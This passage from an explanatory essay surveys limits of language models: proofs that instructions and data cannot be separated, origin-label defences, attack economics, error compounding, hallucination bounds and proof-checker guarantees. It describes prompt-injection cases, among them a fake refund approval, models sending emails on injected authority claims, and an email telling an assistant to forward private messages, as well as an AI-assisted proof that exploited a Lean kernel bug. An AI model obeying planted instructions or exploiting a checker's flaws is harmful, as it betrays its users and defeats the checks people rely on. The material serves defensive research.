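The mixture argument mainly concerns jailbreaks. Prompt injection has the more specific cause that David C described, which is that instructions and data share a single sequence of tokens. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, try to turn this diagnosis into a theorem.

They consider models that process trusted instructions and untrusted text together, with no unforgeable label showing where each piece of text came from. The model's output also determines what they call control decisions, such as whether to refuse a request, use a tool or write to memory. They want these decisions to depend only on what the untrusted text means, so the model must give every control decision exactly the same probability for any two versions of a document with the same meaning. They argue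 in three steps that no such model can guarantee this.

1. Nobody can perfectly recover where a piece of text came from by looking at the model's internal representation of it. The word "the" starts out as the same list of numbers in an instruction and in a CV. The best possible guess is wrong with probability (1 − TV)/2, where TV measures how different the representations of trusted and untrusted text are, from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap. If TV is 0.9, the error rate is 5%.
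2. The untrusted text influences the control decisions, because the model computes them from a weighted combination of everything in the prompt. A model without this influence could not answer questions about a document.
3. There are endless ways to express the same meaning, and training covers a finite number of them. Correct decisions on those do not guarantee correct decisions on the rest.

Pant and colleagues conclude that the property fails for some pair of documents, but the third step establishes only that training examples cannot guarantee it. The property could still hold for every pair. The argument is a sound reason not to trust training as a proof of security, but it does not show that every trained model has a flaw.

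The property is also a poor match for security against prompt injection. A model violates it if a paraphrase changes the probability of refusal from 99.98% to 99.99%, but would satisfy it by obeying planted instructions however they were worded. Pant and colleagues tried five known kinds of attack on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and both models refused every time, though the length and phrasing of their replies changed.

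Unlike the theorem about wrappers, this argument covers retrained models, as long as their design stays the same. It does not cover models with separate encoders for instructions and data, models with unforgeable labels of origin, or systems in which an outside program authorises tool use. Pant and colleagues list all of these as exceptions, and say that they are ruling out perfect prevention rather than useful mitigation.

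### Would separate channels escape?

These exceptions support the view that other architectures are possible. *Origin Is All You Need* (Zhang, Huang and Gu, 2026) builds one by modifying four small open models. The application labels every token as coming from the developer, the model, the user or an untrusted source. The modified model then applies a large penalty when it computes how much an untrusted token should influence the user's text or the model's own output. An attacker who controls a web page cannot change the label its text receives.

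On three test sets unlike the training data, attacks on the modified Llama-3-8B succeeded at most 0.03% of the time. When the researchers switched off the penalty, most attacks succeeded. Attacks optimised with full access to the modified model's weights succeeded about 1.5% of the time, compared with about 50% for the original. The design makes attacks much less likely to succeed but does not guarantee security, because the penalty on untrusted text is large but finite and reduces the text's influence without removing it.

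The harder problem is that people usually want an assistant to use what it reads. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their design suppresses any text labelled untrusted, whether it is legitimate or an attack. In their training data, only the planted instruction had this label, and the document around it counted as trusted. But a web page does not arrive with the planted instruction marked, so an application that fetches one would have to label the whole page untrusted, and the assistant could then hardly summarise it.

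Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, argue that separating instructions from data would not be enough to stop prompt injections. Suppose an email asks for a travel refund and says the head of department has approved it. The approval claim is data, and whether the assistant should pay depends on whether it is true. If the assistant ignores such claims, it will refuse genuine refunds, but if it accepts them, it will pay fraudulent ones. They argue informally from cases like this that no fixed policy can stop every such attack without also blocking some legitimate requests.

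The researchers tested the idea on 4,200 pairs of emails that differed in one clause. In one version of each pair, that clause claimed the assistant had authority to act. Two prompt injection detectors were close to guessing at telling the versions apart, scoring 0.43 and 0.59, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers also compared Llama-3.3-70B with a version trained to resist prompt injection. When the user had authorised only reading and the email claimed authority, the original model sent an email 54% of the time and the trained version 88%. Each model sent emails at almost the same rate when given the neutral version, so the false claim was not the main cause. The models were bad at recognising what the user had authorised.

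The argument about the refund depends on the assistant having no way to check the email. A clerk who received it could phone the head of department, and an assistant with access to the approval records could look up the approval. A design that stopped the assistant from following instructions in documents would still leave ordinary fraud, but organisations already have procedures for that. None of these theorems rules out such a design, so Schneier's "we know" is too strong as a claim about every possible architecture. The claim is plausible for present models, though more because of how they work than because of the proofs.

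### Imperfect and inadequate defences

The statement that some attack will always succeed is true whether one prompt in a billion works or half of them do. Suppose attackers make 10,000 attempts a year against a company's assistant, each with the same chance of success.

| Chance per attempt | Expected successes a year | Yearly loss at £500 each | Yearly loss at £50 million each |
|---|---|---|---|
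| 1 in 50 | 200 | £100,000 | £10 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | £500 | £50 million |
| 1 in a million | 0.01 | £5 | £500,000 |

Every row describes an imperfect defence. If a successful attack costs £500, the company can easily tolerate a rate of 1 in 10,000. If it costs £50 million, even a rate of 1 in a million may be too high, and the company might do better to limit what the assistant can do.

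This is why both halves of Schneier's remark can be true. On the benchmark discussed in the post, the chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. None of the theorems sets a lower limit on that figure.

The table is too optimistic in one respect, because attackers can reuse successful attacks. Robinson pointed out in the same discussion that a released model's weights stay fixed, so a successful attack keeps working until the developer changes the model. A new filter might also stop it. A single discovery could raise the success rate from one in a million to nearly 100% for everyone who learns of it.

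The cost of finding a working attack may therefore matter more than the share of prompts that work. If one prompt in a billion works and each attempt costs a penny, a random search will cost about £10 million on average. An attacker who learns from failed attempts might spend far less. Wolf and colleagues put an upper limit on how long a working prompt needs to be, but there are so many possible four-sentence prompts that we can infer little from this limit about the cost of finding one that works. Ball and colleagues prove that harmful prompts can be produced with little computation, but only for the model they constructed. Developers have to estimate the cost for a model in use by attacking it.

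## Proofs about reasoning limits and false answers

Language models also make mistakes when nobody is attacking them, and according to three well-known arguments, they always will. These arguments concern how much a model can compute before it answers, how errors build up over many steps, and how a model responds to questions about facts it never learned. The mathematics is mostly sound, but each argument assumes conditions that developers can change. A model can avoid at least part of the corresponding limit by writing out its working, correcting its mistakes or declining to answer.

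### Following swaps among five cups

Five cups stand in a row in the order ABCDE. Swapping the first cup with the second gives BACDE, then swapping the second with the fifth gives BECDA, and then swapping the first with the third gives CEBDA. A person with a pencil can follow a list of swaps of any length, because there are only 120 possible orders and each swap turns one of them into another.

A language model that must answer at once cannot write down intermediate steps. Almost all current models are transformers, a type of neural network that passes the whole prompt through a fixed number of layers. Each layer processes all the tokens at the same time, using a mechanism called attention to combine information from different positions. This parallel design makes it practical to train very large models, but it also means the model performs the same number of consecutive operations for a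 problem with ten swaps as for one with ten thousand.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that such a transformer can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, provided that the precision of its internal numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the prompt's length. A problem is in TC⁰ if circuits of a fixed depth can solve it, meaning that the longest path from input to output doesn't grow with the input's length. The number of gates may grow, up to a fixed power of that length. Each gate counts how many of its inputs are 1 and compares the count with a threshold. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the result to far higher precision than any practical model uses.

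The five-cup problem is almost certainly outside TC⁰. David Barrington showed in the 1980s that it is as hard as any problem in another class, NC¹, so a TC⁰ solution for five cups would mean that the two classes are the same. Most theorists doubt that they are, though nobody has ruled it out. The four-cup problem does belong to TC⁰.

Merrill and Sabharwal stress that the limit applies only to sufficiently long inputs. A transformer could combine the swaps in parallel, merging 1 with 2, 3 with 4 and so on into single rearrangements, and later layers could combine the results in pairs again. Each round halves the number of rearrangements, so 100 swaps need 7 rounds and 1,000 need 10. A model with dozens of layers might handle quite long lists, but for any fixed number of layers some lists are too long.

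In practice, models that answer immediately fail on much simpler problems. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words, then asked them to add the numbers for a few of those words. Adding a list of numbers is in TC⁰, so the theorem does not rule it out for transformers. Yet without written steps, even the very large models DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not add more than six numbers with 80% accuracy. The theorem limits what any choice of weights could achieve, but training may find weights that do much worse.

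### What written steps add

The theorem does not cover a model that reads its own output. If the model writes down the new order of the cups after every swap, it needs only the latest order and the next swap, so each step takes the same small amount of work. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how much a transformer gains from a given number of written steps.

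| Written steps, for an input of n tokens | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most problems that a computer can solve with a logarithmic amount of memory |
| About n | Any problem that requires tracking a fixed number of states, including the five cups |
| Up to a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³ | Exactly the class P, the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a time that is a fixed power of n |

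Merrill and Sabharwal prove that written steps give this much power by showing how a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that moves along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time. Each token that the transformer writes records one step of the machine. The next step depends on the symbol now in front of the machine, so the transformer has to retrieve that symbol. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a survey of such results, describes how the transformer can compute the machine's position by adding up the movements recorded so far. Attention then looks up what the machine last wrote there. For this lookup, Merrill and Sabharwal convert positions into lists of numbers that match perfectly only when the positions are equal.

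This removes the limit on consecutive steps, but the theorem is about what suitable weights could do and does not establish that training will find them. It assumes an idealised form of attention and a slight change to the standard design. Long computations may also require too much computing power, and Merrill and Sabharwal consider a polynomial number of steps with a large model "likely intractable in practice". The theorem does not rule out an imperfect model writing down the wrong order of the cups at step 40.

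### How errors build up

The computer scientist Yann LeCun turned this risk into one of the best-known arguments against current language models. If each step is right with probability p, independently of the others, and the model can never repair an error, then all n steps are right with probability pⁿ.

| Accuracy per step | Chance that 100 steps are all right | Steps at which the chance is about even |
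|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 7 |
| 99% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 6,931 |

LeCun applies the formula to single tokens. A model with 99% accuracy per token would have about a 50% chance of making an error within 69 tokens, or roughly 50 words, so it would usually go wrong within a paragraph. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* quotes his conclusion about language models: "They cannot be made factual, non-toxic, etc."

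Sinha and colleagues draw a more hopeful conclusion from the same algebra. A model with per-step accuracy p can complete ln(s)/ln(p) steps with a success rate of s, so cutting its per-step error rate to a tenth makes the achievable task about ten times as long. Improving accuracy from 99% to 99.9%, which looks trivial in a test of single steps, raises the number of steps a model can complete half the time from 69 to 693. If the model must succeed nine times out of ten, 99.9% accuracy allows only about 105 steps.

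The formula is correct if its assumptions hold. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists three: the error rate is constant, errors are independent, and no error is recoverable. LeCun acknowledged that independence is "a very strong assumption" in his Lex Fridman Podcast interview (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*).

In practice, errors are not independent, and earlier ones can make later ones more likely. In another experiment, Sinha and colleagues gave models one word per turn and asked them to keep a running total. They replaced the models' earlier answers with a mixture of right and wrong ones and measured accuracy on the hundredth turn. The more wrong answers they inserted, the more mistakes the models made. Very large models were almost perfect after a history without errors, but they too got worse as the share of errors rose. The researchers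 suggest that this happens because models are trained to produce the most likely continuation, and another mistake is more likely after a history full of them.

*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a rough formula for this effect. If the error rate starts at q and c measures the influence of earlier errors, the rate at step t is about q(1 + c)ᵗ⁻¹. With illustrative values of 1% for q and 5% for c, the rate reaches 11% by step 50. The formula is a qualitative sketch and has not been fitted to data. The effect does not change the chance of a flawless run, because there are no errors to imitate before the first one, but it makes a model less likely to recover after an error.

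LeCun's argument depends more on the assumption that a model cannot recover from errors than on the assumption that errors are independent. Suppose that a model on the right track leaves it with probability 1% at each step, and that a model on the wrong track returns with probability 10%. After 100 steps, the chance that it is on the right track is 91%, compared with 37% if it could never return. After 1,000 steps, the chance is still 91%, because departures and returns balance out. If the probability of returning is 50% instead of 10%, the chance is 98%. Miranda proposes testing whether a probability model that allows recovery fits real systems better than pⁿ, but reports no results.

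Sinha and colleagues found that training can at least stop errors from spreading. Some of the Qwen3 models had learned through reinforcement learning to write a chain of thought before each answer, and their accuracy on the hundredth turn held steady even when every earlier answer was wrong. A turn counted as correct if the model added the new number properly, even to a wrong total. These models had therefore stopped imitating earlier errors, but that alone would not correct a total that was already wrong.

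To repair it, a model would have to add everything up again. When the researchers told models to do this on every turn, the Gemma3 models improved at first, but the extra text filled their context window (the limited amount of text a model can take into account), and their accuracy then fell more sharply. The Qwen3 models hardly improved, and sometimes made arithmetic errors while checking.

An outside check is more dependable where one exists. Suppose that a proof checker or a software test catches every wrong step, and that each attempt at a step has an independent 99% chance of being right. Allowing two attempts cuts the failure rate per step from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, so the length of task with an even chance of success rises from 69 steps to about 6,900. But a second attempt cannot undo some mistakes, such as sending a customer's records to the wrong address, even if the agent notices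 immediately.

There is also evidence against assuming a constant error rate per token. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) points out that if errors built up uniformly, asking a model the same question several times would produce different failures. But in reasoning tasks, the most common answer is often more accurate than a single attempt. Some deviations are also harmless. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) still assumes that one error distorts everything after it, but counts an output as acceptable if it is close enough to the correct one.

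The error rate, which LeCun's formula takes as given, may also have a cause that developers can address. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) attributes mistakes on long, simple tasks to imprecise attention, which fails to pick out the right token from many similar ones. A formula based on this idea matched the measured error rates in several cases, including some in which the prompt spelled out the method.

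In the interview, LeCun proposes replacing the architecture with a system that searches for a good answer in an abstract form, guided by a score of how well the answer fits the question, before putting it into words. This would avoid committing to an answer one token at a time. However, the system could be no more reliable than its score, which would also come from training and could be wrong about unfamiliar questions.

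### Why base models make up facts

A model may correct a miscount by counting again, but it can't work out a stranger's birthday by reasoning. Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound on how often a base model makes false statements about facts like birthdays, even if its training text contains no errors. The bound extends an earlier result by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023).

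They compare writing true statements with the easier task of recognising them. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true ones drawn from the training text and half are false ones chosen at random. The model's own probabilities can serve as answers, with the test counting a statement as accepted if the model gives it a probability above 1/F, where F is the number of possible false statements. If T is the number of true ones, then

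rate of false output ≥ 2 × (error rate on the test) − T/F − δ.

Here δ is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the accepted statements and their share of the training text. The proof considers the two ways of failing the test.

1. The model may accept a false statement. Every such statement has a probability above 1/F, so if the model accepts a tenth of them, it produces false statements at least a tenth of the time.
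2. The model may reject true statements. If these make up a tenth of the training text and δ is close to zero, the model gives about a tenth of its probability to rejected statements. The true ones among them can absorb at most T/F of this, because each has a probability no higher than 1/F. The rest goes to false statements.
3. True and false statements each make up half of the test, so each kind of failure counts for half in the error rate. Doubling the error rate therefore gives the bound.

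For birthdays, the bound depends on the share of facts that appear only once in training. Alan Turing found that the chance of the next item being new is roughly the share of the sample made up of items seen exactly once. If 20 of a birdwatcher's 100 sightings are of species seen only once, the next bird has about a 20% chance of being a new species. Likewise, if 20% of birthday statements in the training text concern people whose birthday appears only once, about 20% of future questions will concern people whose birthday never appeared. The training text doesn't contain those dates, so a base model will generate made-up dates for most of these people.

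The exact bound subtracts some correction terms. Let s be the share of facts seen once, W the number of wrong answers to each question, and N the number of training examples. Then, with at least 99% probability,

rate of false output ≥ s − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

With s at 20%, 364 wrong dates per person and δ at zero, the bound is 18% for 100 million examples but only 8% for one million. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some training method achieves a rate close to s, so the bound could not be much higher. However, it assumes that the facts follow no pattern. *Innovation* (2026) notes that the 2023 version of the bound becomes vacuous when the training text is too large compared with the number of statements missing from it.

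A model may fail to separate true statements from false ones even when it isn't missing any facts. Kalai and colleagues also consider a model that predicts each word from the previous two. It cannot complete both "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with "his mind", because both end in "out of". It must be wrong at least half the time, however often it has seen both sentences. A model that takes more words into account can tell the two apart.

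### When saying "I don't know" pays

The bound depends on δ being small. Pre-training makes δ small because a model that gave the accepted statements too much or too little total probability would predict better if that probability were adjusted. Later training has no such effect. Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. Their example is a system with a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers, which replies "I don't know" to everything else. It makes no false statements, but it would predict ordinary text poorly.

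Developers can therefore train models to admit ignorance, but the usual tests discourage this. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose that tests state a confidence threshold t in the instructions, award one point for a correct answer and none for "I don't know", and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer.

With a threshold of 90%, the penalty is 0.9/0.1, or 9 points. A model whose answer has a probability c of being right can expect a score of

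c − 9(1 − c) = 10c − 9,

which is above zero only if c is above 0.9. At 95% confidence, answering is worth half a point on average, and at 80% it costs a point. Guessing a stranger's birthday costs nearly 9.

Suppose two models can each reliably answer 700 of 1,000 questions. One abstains on the rest, while the other guesses and gets 30 of them right. Ordinary scoring gives the abstaining model 700 points and the guessing model 730. With the 9-point penalty for each wrong answer, the abstaining model still scores 700, but the guessing model's 270 wrong answers reduce its score to −1,700.

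The rule removes a reward for guessing, but it doesn't give a model a way to work out how confident it should be. A model that is right only 60% of the time when it is 95% sure will keep answering and lose 3 points per question on average. Even a perfectly calibrated model will sometimes be wrong when it answers with 91% confidence. A higher threshold would prevent some of those errors but leave more questions unanswered. A search engine can supply missing facts, but as Kalai and colleagues point out, ordinary scoring still rewards guessing whenever the search fails.

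### Questions that no model can answer

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) reach a much broader conclusion in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, using a different argument. They define hallucination as any difference between a model's answers and those of a function that answers every question correctly. They then prove that for any list of models a computer could generate, there is such a function that every model on the list gets wrong on at least one question.

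If we number the models and the questions, and choose a correct answer to each question that differs from the answer of the model with the same number, every model is wrong at least once. To make every model wrong infinitely often, we can choose a correct answer to each question that differs from the answers of all models up to that number. For example, the correct answer to question 10 then differs from the answers of models 1 to 10, and model 10 is wrong on question 10 and every question after it.

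The proof defines the correct answers so that they contradict every model. If question 7 asks for the capital of France and model 7 answers "Paris", the proof defines the correct answer as something else. Xu and colleagues argue that the result applies to the real world because their formal world is part of it, but the real capital of France doesn't depend on what a model says. The theorem shows that no model can be right under every conceivable set of correct answers, but users only need a model to be right under the actual set.

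The examples Xu and colleagues give of tasks that take too long are more realistic. One is to list every string of a given length that uses only the letters a and b. There are 8 such strings of three letters but more than a billion of thirty letters, so a model with limited time cannot list them all. It could reply that the list is too long, or write a short program to produce it. Xu and colleagues accept that a model can avoid hallucination by declining to answer, and they exempt models that get information from outside sources such as databases. An outside source helps only if it contains information about the right answers. A model with a calculator is still a computer program, so the same construction would produce a function that the pair gets wrong.

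Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, reply that a model can fail on infinitely many questions and still almost never fail in use. For example, it might fail on every prompt longer than a million words, of which there are infinitely many, while users send one such prompt in a billion. They prove that enough good training data and a suitable training method can bring the probability of hallucination as close to zero as desired, given some knowledge of how long prompts tend to be. But they assume nothing about the structure of language, so the guarantee could require far more data than anyone could collect. We can't infer much about an actual model's error rate from either theorem. The bound from Kalai and colleagues is more useful because it depends on quantities that researchers can estimate.

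### Do the failures share a root?

In *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) combine several of these results into a general theory. They discuss five weaknesses of language models: hallucination, poor use of long prompts, faulty reasoning, unreliable retrieval of documents, and errors in combining text with images. They claim that all five reflect "the same underlying triad" of undecidable problems, too little data and finite capacity to store information.

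Each part of the triad does cause some errors. A problem is undecidable if no program can solve every case of it. The standard example is determining whether a program will ever stop. Mohsin and colleagues prove that a model that always answers this question yes or no must be wrong about infinitely many programs. If it were wrong about only finitely many, a list could correct those errors, and the model and the list together would solve an undecidable problem. The proof is sound, but it assumes that the model always answers. Many programs are easy to judge, and for the others, a model can say that it doesn't know.

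Their proof that every model on a list hallucinates infinitely often contains a mistake. It chooses which model to contradict on question k by taking the remainder when k is divided by k + 1. That remainder is always k, so the construction contradicts each model only once. The theorem is still true, because the construction by Xu and colleagues proves it.

The larger problem is that the triad leaves out too much. Tracking five cups is decidable, requires remembering only one of 120 orders, and has as much training data as anyone wants to generate, yet a transformer that answers at once almost certainly cannot do it for lists of every length. The prompt also contained everything the model needed when it answered that Alice's brother has four sisters. Even hallucinations have different causes. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, and it answered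 two or three each time. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing first, spelled out the word and counted one, but spelling out a stranger's name would not have revealed their birthday.

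## Guarantees placed outside the model

Developers can accept that a language model is unreliable and use ordinary software around it to provide guarantees. This software either checks the model's answers before anyone relies on them or limits what those answers can cause. Checking mainly helps with reasoning errors, while limiting actions mainly helps with prompt injection. Both can be principled solutions, because programmers can sometimes prove how the surrounding software will behave whatever the model produces. Filters also sit outside the model, but most are trained models themselves and come with no such proof.

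### Generate and test

Finding an answer is often harder than checking it. In the 24 puzzle, a player has to make 24 from four numbers using ordinary arithmetic. With 4, 7, 8 and 8 this can take a while, but anyone can confirm in seconds that (7 − 8 ÷ 8) × 4 works.

*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) bases a general design for planning and reasoning on this difference.

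1. The model reads the problem and proposes a plan.
2. A set of checkers, called critics, tests the plan. Hard critics test whether it is correct, for example whether each action is possible at that point and whether the total cost stays within the budget. Soft critics judge matters such as style, and may be language models.
3. If a hard critic objects, a controller turns the objections into a new prompt. This may list every error or only ask the model to try again.
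4. The model proposes another plan, and the loop continues until all the hard critics accept one or the attempts run out.

A checker is sound if it never accepts a wrong answer. If the hard critics are sound, the whole loop is sound too, however bad the model is at planning. The model's ability affects only how often the loop finds a plan.

Kambhampati and colleagues report results for Blocks World, a standard exercise in which a planner restacks blocks. GPT-4 alone produced a correct plan for about a third of the problems. With a program called VAL checking its plans, it reached 82% within 15 rounds. On a version that disguised the names of the actions and objects, it reached only about 10%, but in the remaining cases the system returned no plan rather than a wrong one. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so these percentages are a poor guide to current models. Because VAL checks the plans, the system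 would still return no wrong ones if another model replaced GPT-4.

VAL checks a plan against a written description of what each action requires and what it changes. If the description leaves out the rule that the robot's arm can hold only one block, VAL will accept plans that fail on a real robot. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that a language model could draft such descriptions and experts could correct them, once for each kind of task.

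The design loses its guarantee if another language model does the checking. In an experiment on colouring the points of a network so that no two connected points share a colour, GPT-4 did worse when it criticised its own answers than when it gave a single answer. It rejected correct colourings and sometimes ended with a wrong one.

Even a checker that accepts every right answer and only 1% of wrong ones may not be enough. If the model is right on 1% of its attempts, then out of 10,000 attempts the checker accepts 100 right answers and 99 wrong ones, so about half of what it accepts is wrong. If the model were right half the time, the same checker would accept 5,000 right answers and 50 wrong ones, and only about 1% would be wrong. A checker therefore has to be strictest on the hardest problems, where models rarely succeed and people most want help.

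### How Lean checks a proof

Mathematics has the strictest checkers. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean is the most popular proof checker among mathematicians.

1. Someone writes the theorem in Lean's language. Every term needs an exact definition, which often comes from Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems and more than 100,000 definitions.
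2. A person or an AI system writes a proof. It can cite theorems from Mathlib and call small programs that fill in routine steps.
3. Lean expands this into a complete proof that leaves no inference implicit.
4. A small program called the kernel checks every inference, and rejects the proof if any of them breaks the rules.

Both the source of a proof and the software that expands it can be completely unreliable, because the kernel checks what they produce. It doesn't matter whether a language model understood the mathematics or guessed. People still have to trust the formal statement, the axioms and the kernel.

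A formal statement can be wrong in a way that is easy to miss. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematics blog Xena, gives a two-line attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. According to the theorem, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n of at least 3. Lean accepts the two lines as a meaningful statement, but the statement is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

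Lean code may also prove less than a reader assumes. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers. According to the Xena post, 290 of the theorems came with Lean code, and for about 38 of them the code did not state the paper's main result. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed so.

Axioms need checking because Lean allows an author to add new ones. Someone could "prove" any theorem by adding it as an axiom, and the kernel would accept the proof. Lean can list every axiom a proof depends on, so this trick is easy to detect by checking the list. Most of Mathlib relies on three standard axioms, including the axiom of choice.

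### When the checker is wrong

Kernels, like other programs, can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a purported disproof of the Collatz conjecture, which says that you will always reach 1 if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd. An AI system helped produce the disproof, and Lean accepted it. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that the proof was invalid and exploited a missing check in the kernel. Lean's developers fixed the bug an hour after receiving a report.

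Mathematicians guard against such bugs by running a proof through a second, independently written kernel. The false disproof also passed one such kernel, nanoda, but only in a version that was a week out of date. That version performed the check that Lean had missed but lacked a different one, and the proof exploited both gaps. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, compares relying on a second checker to towing a spare car in case the first breaks down, only to find that the spare doesn't work either. He knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed.

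De Moura, who created Lean, reports some contrary evidence. After the Collatz episode, an OpenAI researcher used an AI system specialised in cybersecurity to search for more mistakes in Lean's kernel. It found several, and nanoda caught all of them. Two independent checkers protect well against accidental bugs, because an invalid proof would have to hit a bug in each by chance. They protect less well against someone who searches for an invalid proof that passes both, and AI systems have made that search much easier.

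Lean's developers responded with checkers that are themselves proved correct. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) describes one, con-leche, which Claude wrote under the close supervision of the computer scientist Joachim Breitner. Con-leche comes with a proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, provided the set theory behind the proof is consistent. The proof rules out the kind of programming mistake that let the Collatz disproof through, and addresses the worry that Lean's logic itself might be flawed.

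Some trust is still necessary, because Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche, which makes the argument partly circular, and the compiler that turns con-leche into a working program could have bugs. Breitner therefore had AI translate con-leche into Rust and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. A compiler bug would now have to affect both languages in the same way. Some people also feared that AI systems would exploit kernel bugs to avoid finding a real proof. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Breitner reports seeing no system do this unless asked to.

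### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

These precautions mattered in November 2026. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the zeta function, a function of complex numbers closely tied to the distribution of the primes. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that all its other zeros have a real part of 1/2.

On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis found with Claude. It had about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. Reading it at one line per second, without sleeping, would take more than six months. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities (2026), in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, certified that both the statement and the proof were correct.

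| What could have been wrong | How people checked it |
|---|---|
| The code might not compile | Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof |
| It might prove a different theorem | Two independent tools compared the theorem with the statement in Mathlib |
| It might rest on extra assumptions | Lean's list of axioms contained only the three standard ones |
| A kernel might have a bug | Lean's own kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several checkers by other people all accepted the proof |
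| The files might contain code that interferes with a checker | The checkers ran on an exported copy that contained no executable code |

*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described the formal statement more than a year before the proof, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit Claude's argument. The statement is also short. In ordinary notation, it says that if ζ(s) = 0, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. The zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns an arbitrary one and the statement excludes that point. A number theorist can check a detail like this in minutes, without reading any of the 17 million lines.

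Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the version of con-leche supplied with Lean at first declined to give a verdict, because it did not support one construction in the proof. A newer version accepted the proof in just over three minutes. A sound checker should decline when given input it does not support, and language models often fail to do the same when they lack an answer.

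Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran separate checks at the University of Waterloo and got the same result. On 25 November a group at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a version of only 76,000 lines, which six kernels also accepted. Rubinstein has also been writing a guide to the argument for human readers. The 265-page draft of 22 November reduced the central inequality to thirteen hypotheses but did not fully prove any of them. Mathematicians could therefore be sure the theorem was true before they had a complete explanation of it in ordinary mathematical prose.

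The result is the best evidence that an unreliable model can produce completely reliable output. Claude may have made any number of mistakes while searching, but none could remain in the final proof. However, the guarantee covers only one theorem, not Claude's answers on other subjects. It was possible because mathematicians had already agreed on exactly what counted as success.

### Confused deputies and least privilege

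A proof checker can reject a bad proof before it does any harm. But an assistant that sends emails or makes payments may do harm before anyone checks its work, so developers need to limit its actions in advance.

David C's term "confused deputy" comes from an incident that the computer scientist Norm Hardy described in 1988. A compiler, a program that translates code, ran on a computer with many users. It had permission to write in a system folder, which held its usage statistics and the billing records. Users could choose a file for the compiler's debugging output, and when one of them entered the name of the billing file, the compiler overwrote the billing records. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it could not tell whose authority it was using.

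An assistant that obeys an instruction hidden in an email makes the same mistake. It has the user's authority to send messages and uses it on the attacker's behalf.

The usual precaution is least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the permissions its job requires. An assistant that only summarises documents, for example, should have no way to send email. An attacker who plants instructions in a document can then still corrupt the summary, but cannot make the assistant send email, however the instructions are worded, because the software around the model does not allow it.

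Least privilege works less well for a general assistant, whose job is to read whatever arrives and act on it. One response is to make the assistant less general. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes researchers who propose designs that "explicitly prevent" agents "from solving arbitrary tasks". Another response is to grant only the permissions each request needs, before the assistant reads anything an attacker could have written.

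### How CaMeL sends an email

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) presents CaMeL, which uses two language models. A privileged model sees the user's request and writes a plan, while a quarantined model reads untrusted text but cannot use tools. The programmer Willison proposed this division in 2023, and his article *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) explains what CaMeL adds to it.

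Suppose a user asks the assistant to remind Bob about tomorrow's meeting and to take Bob's address from the last email that arrived. But an attacker sent that email, and it contains an instruction to forward the user's private messages.

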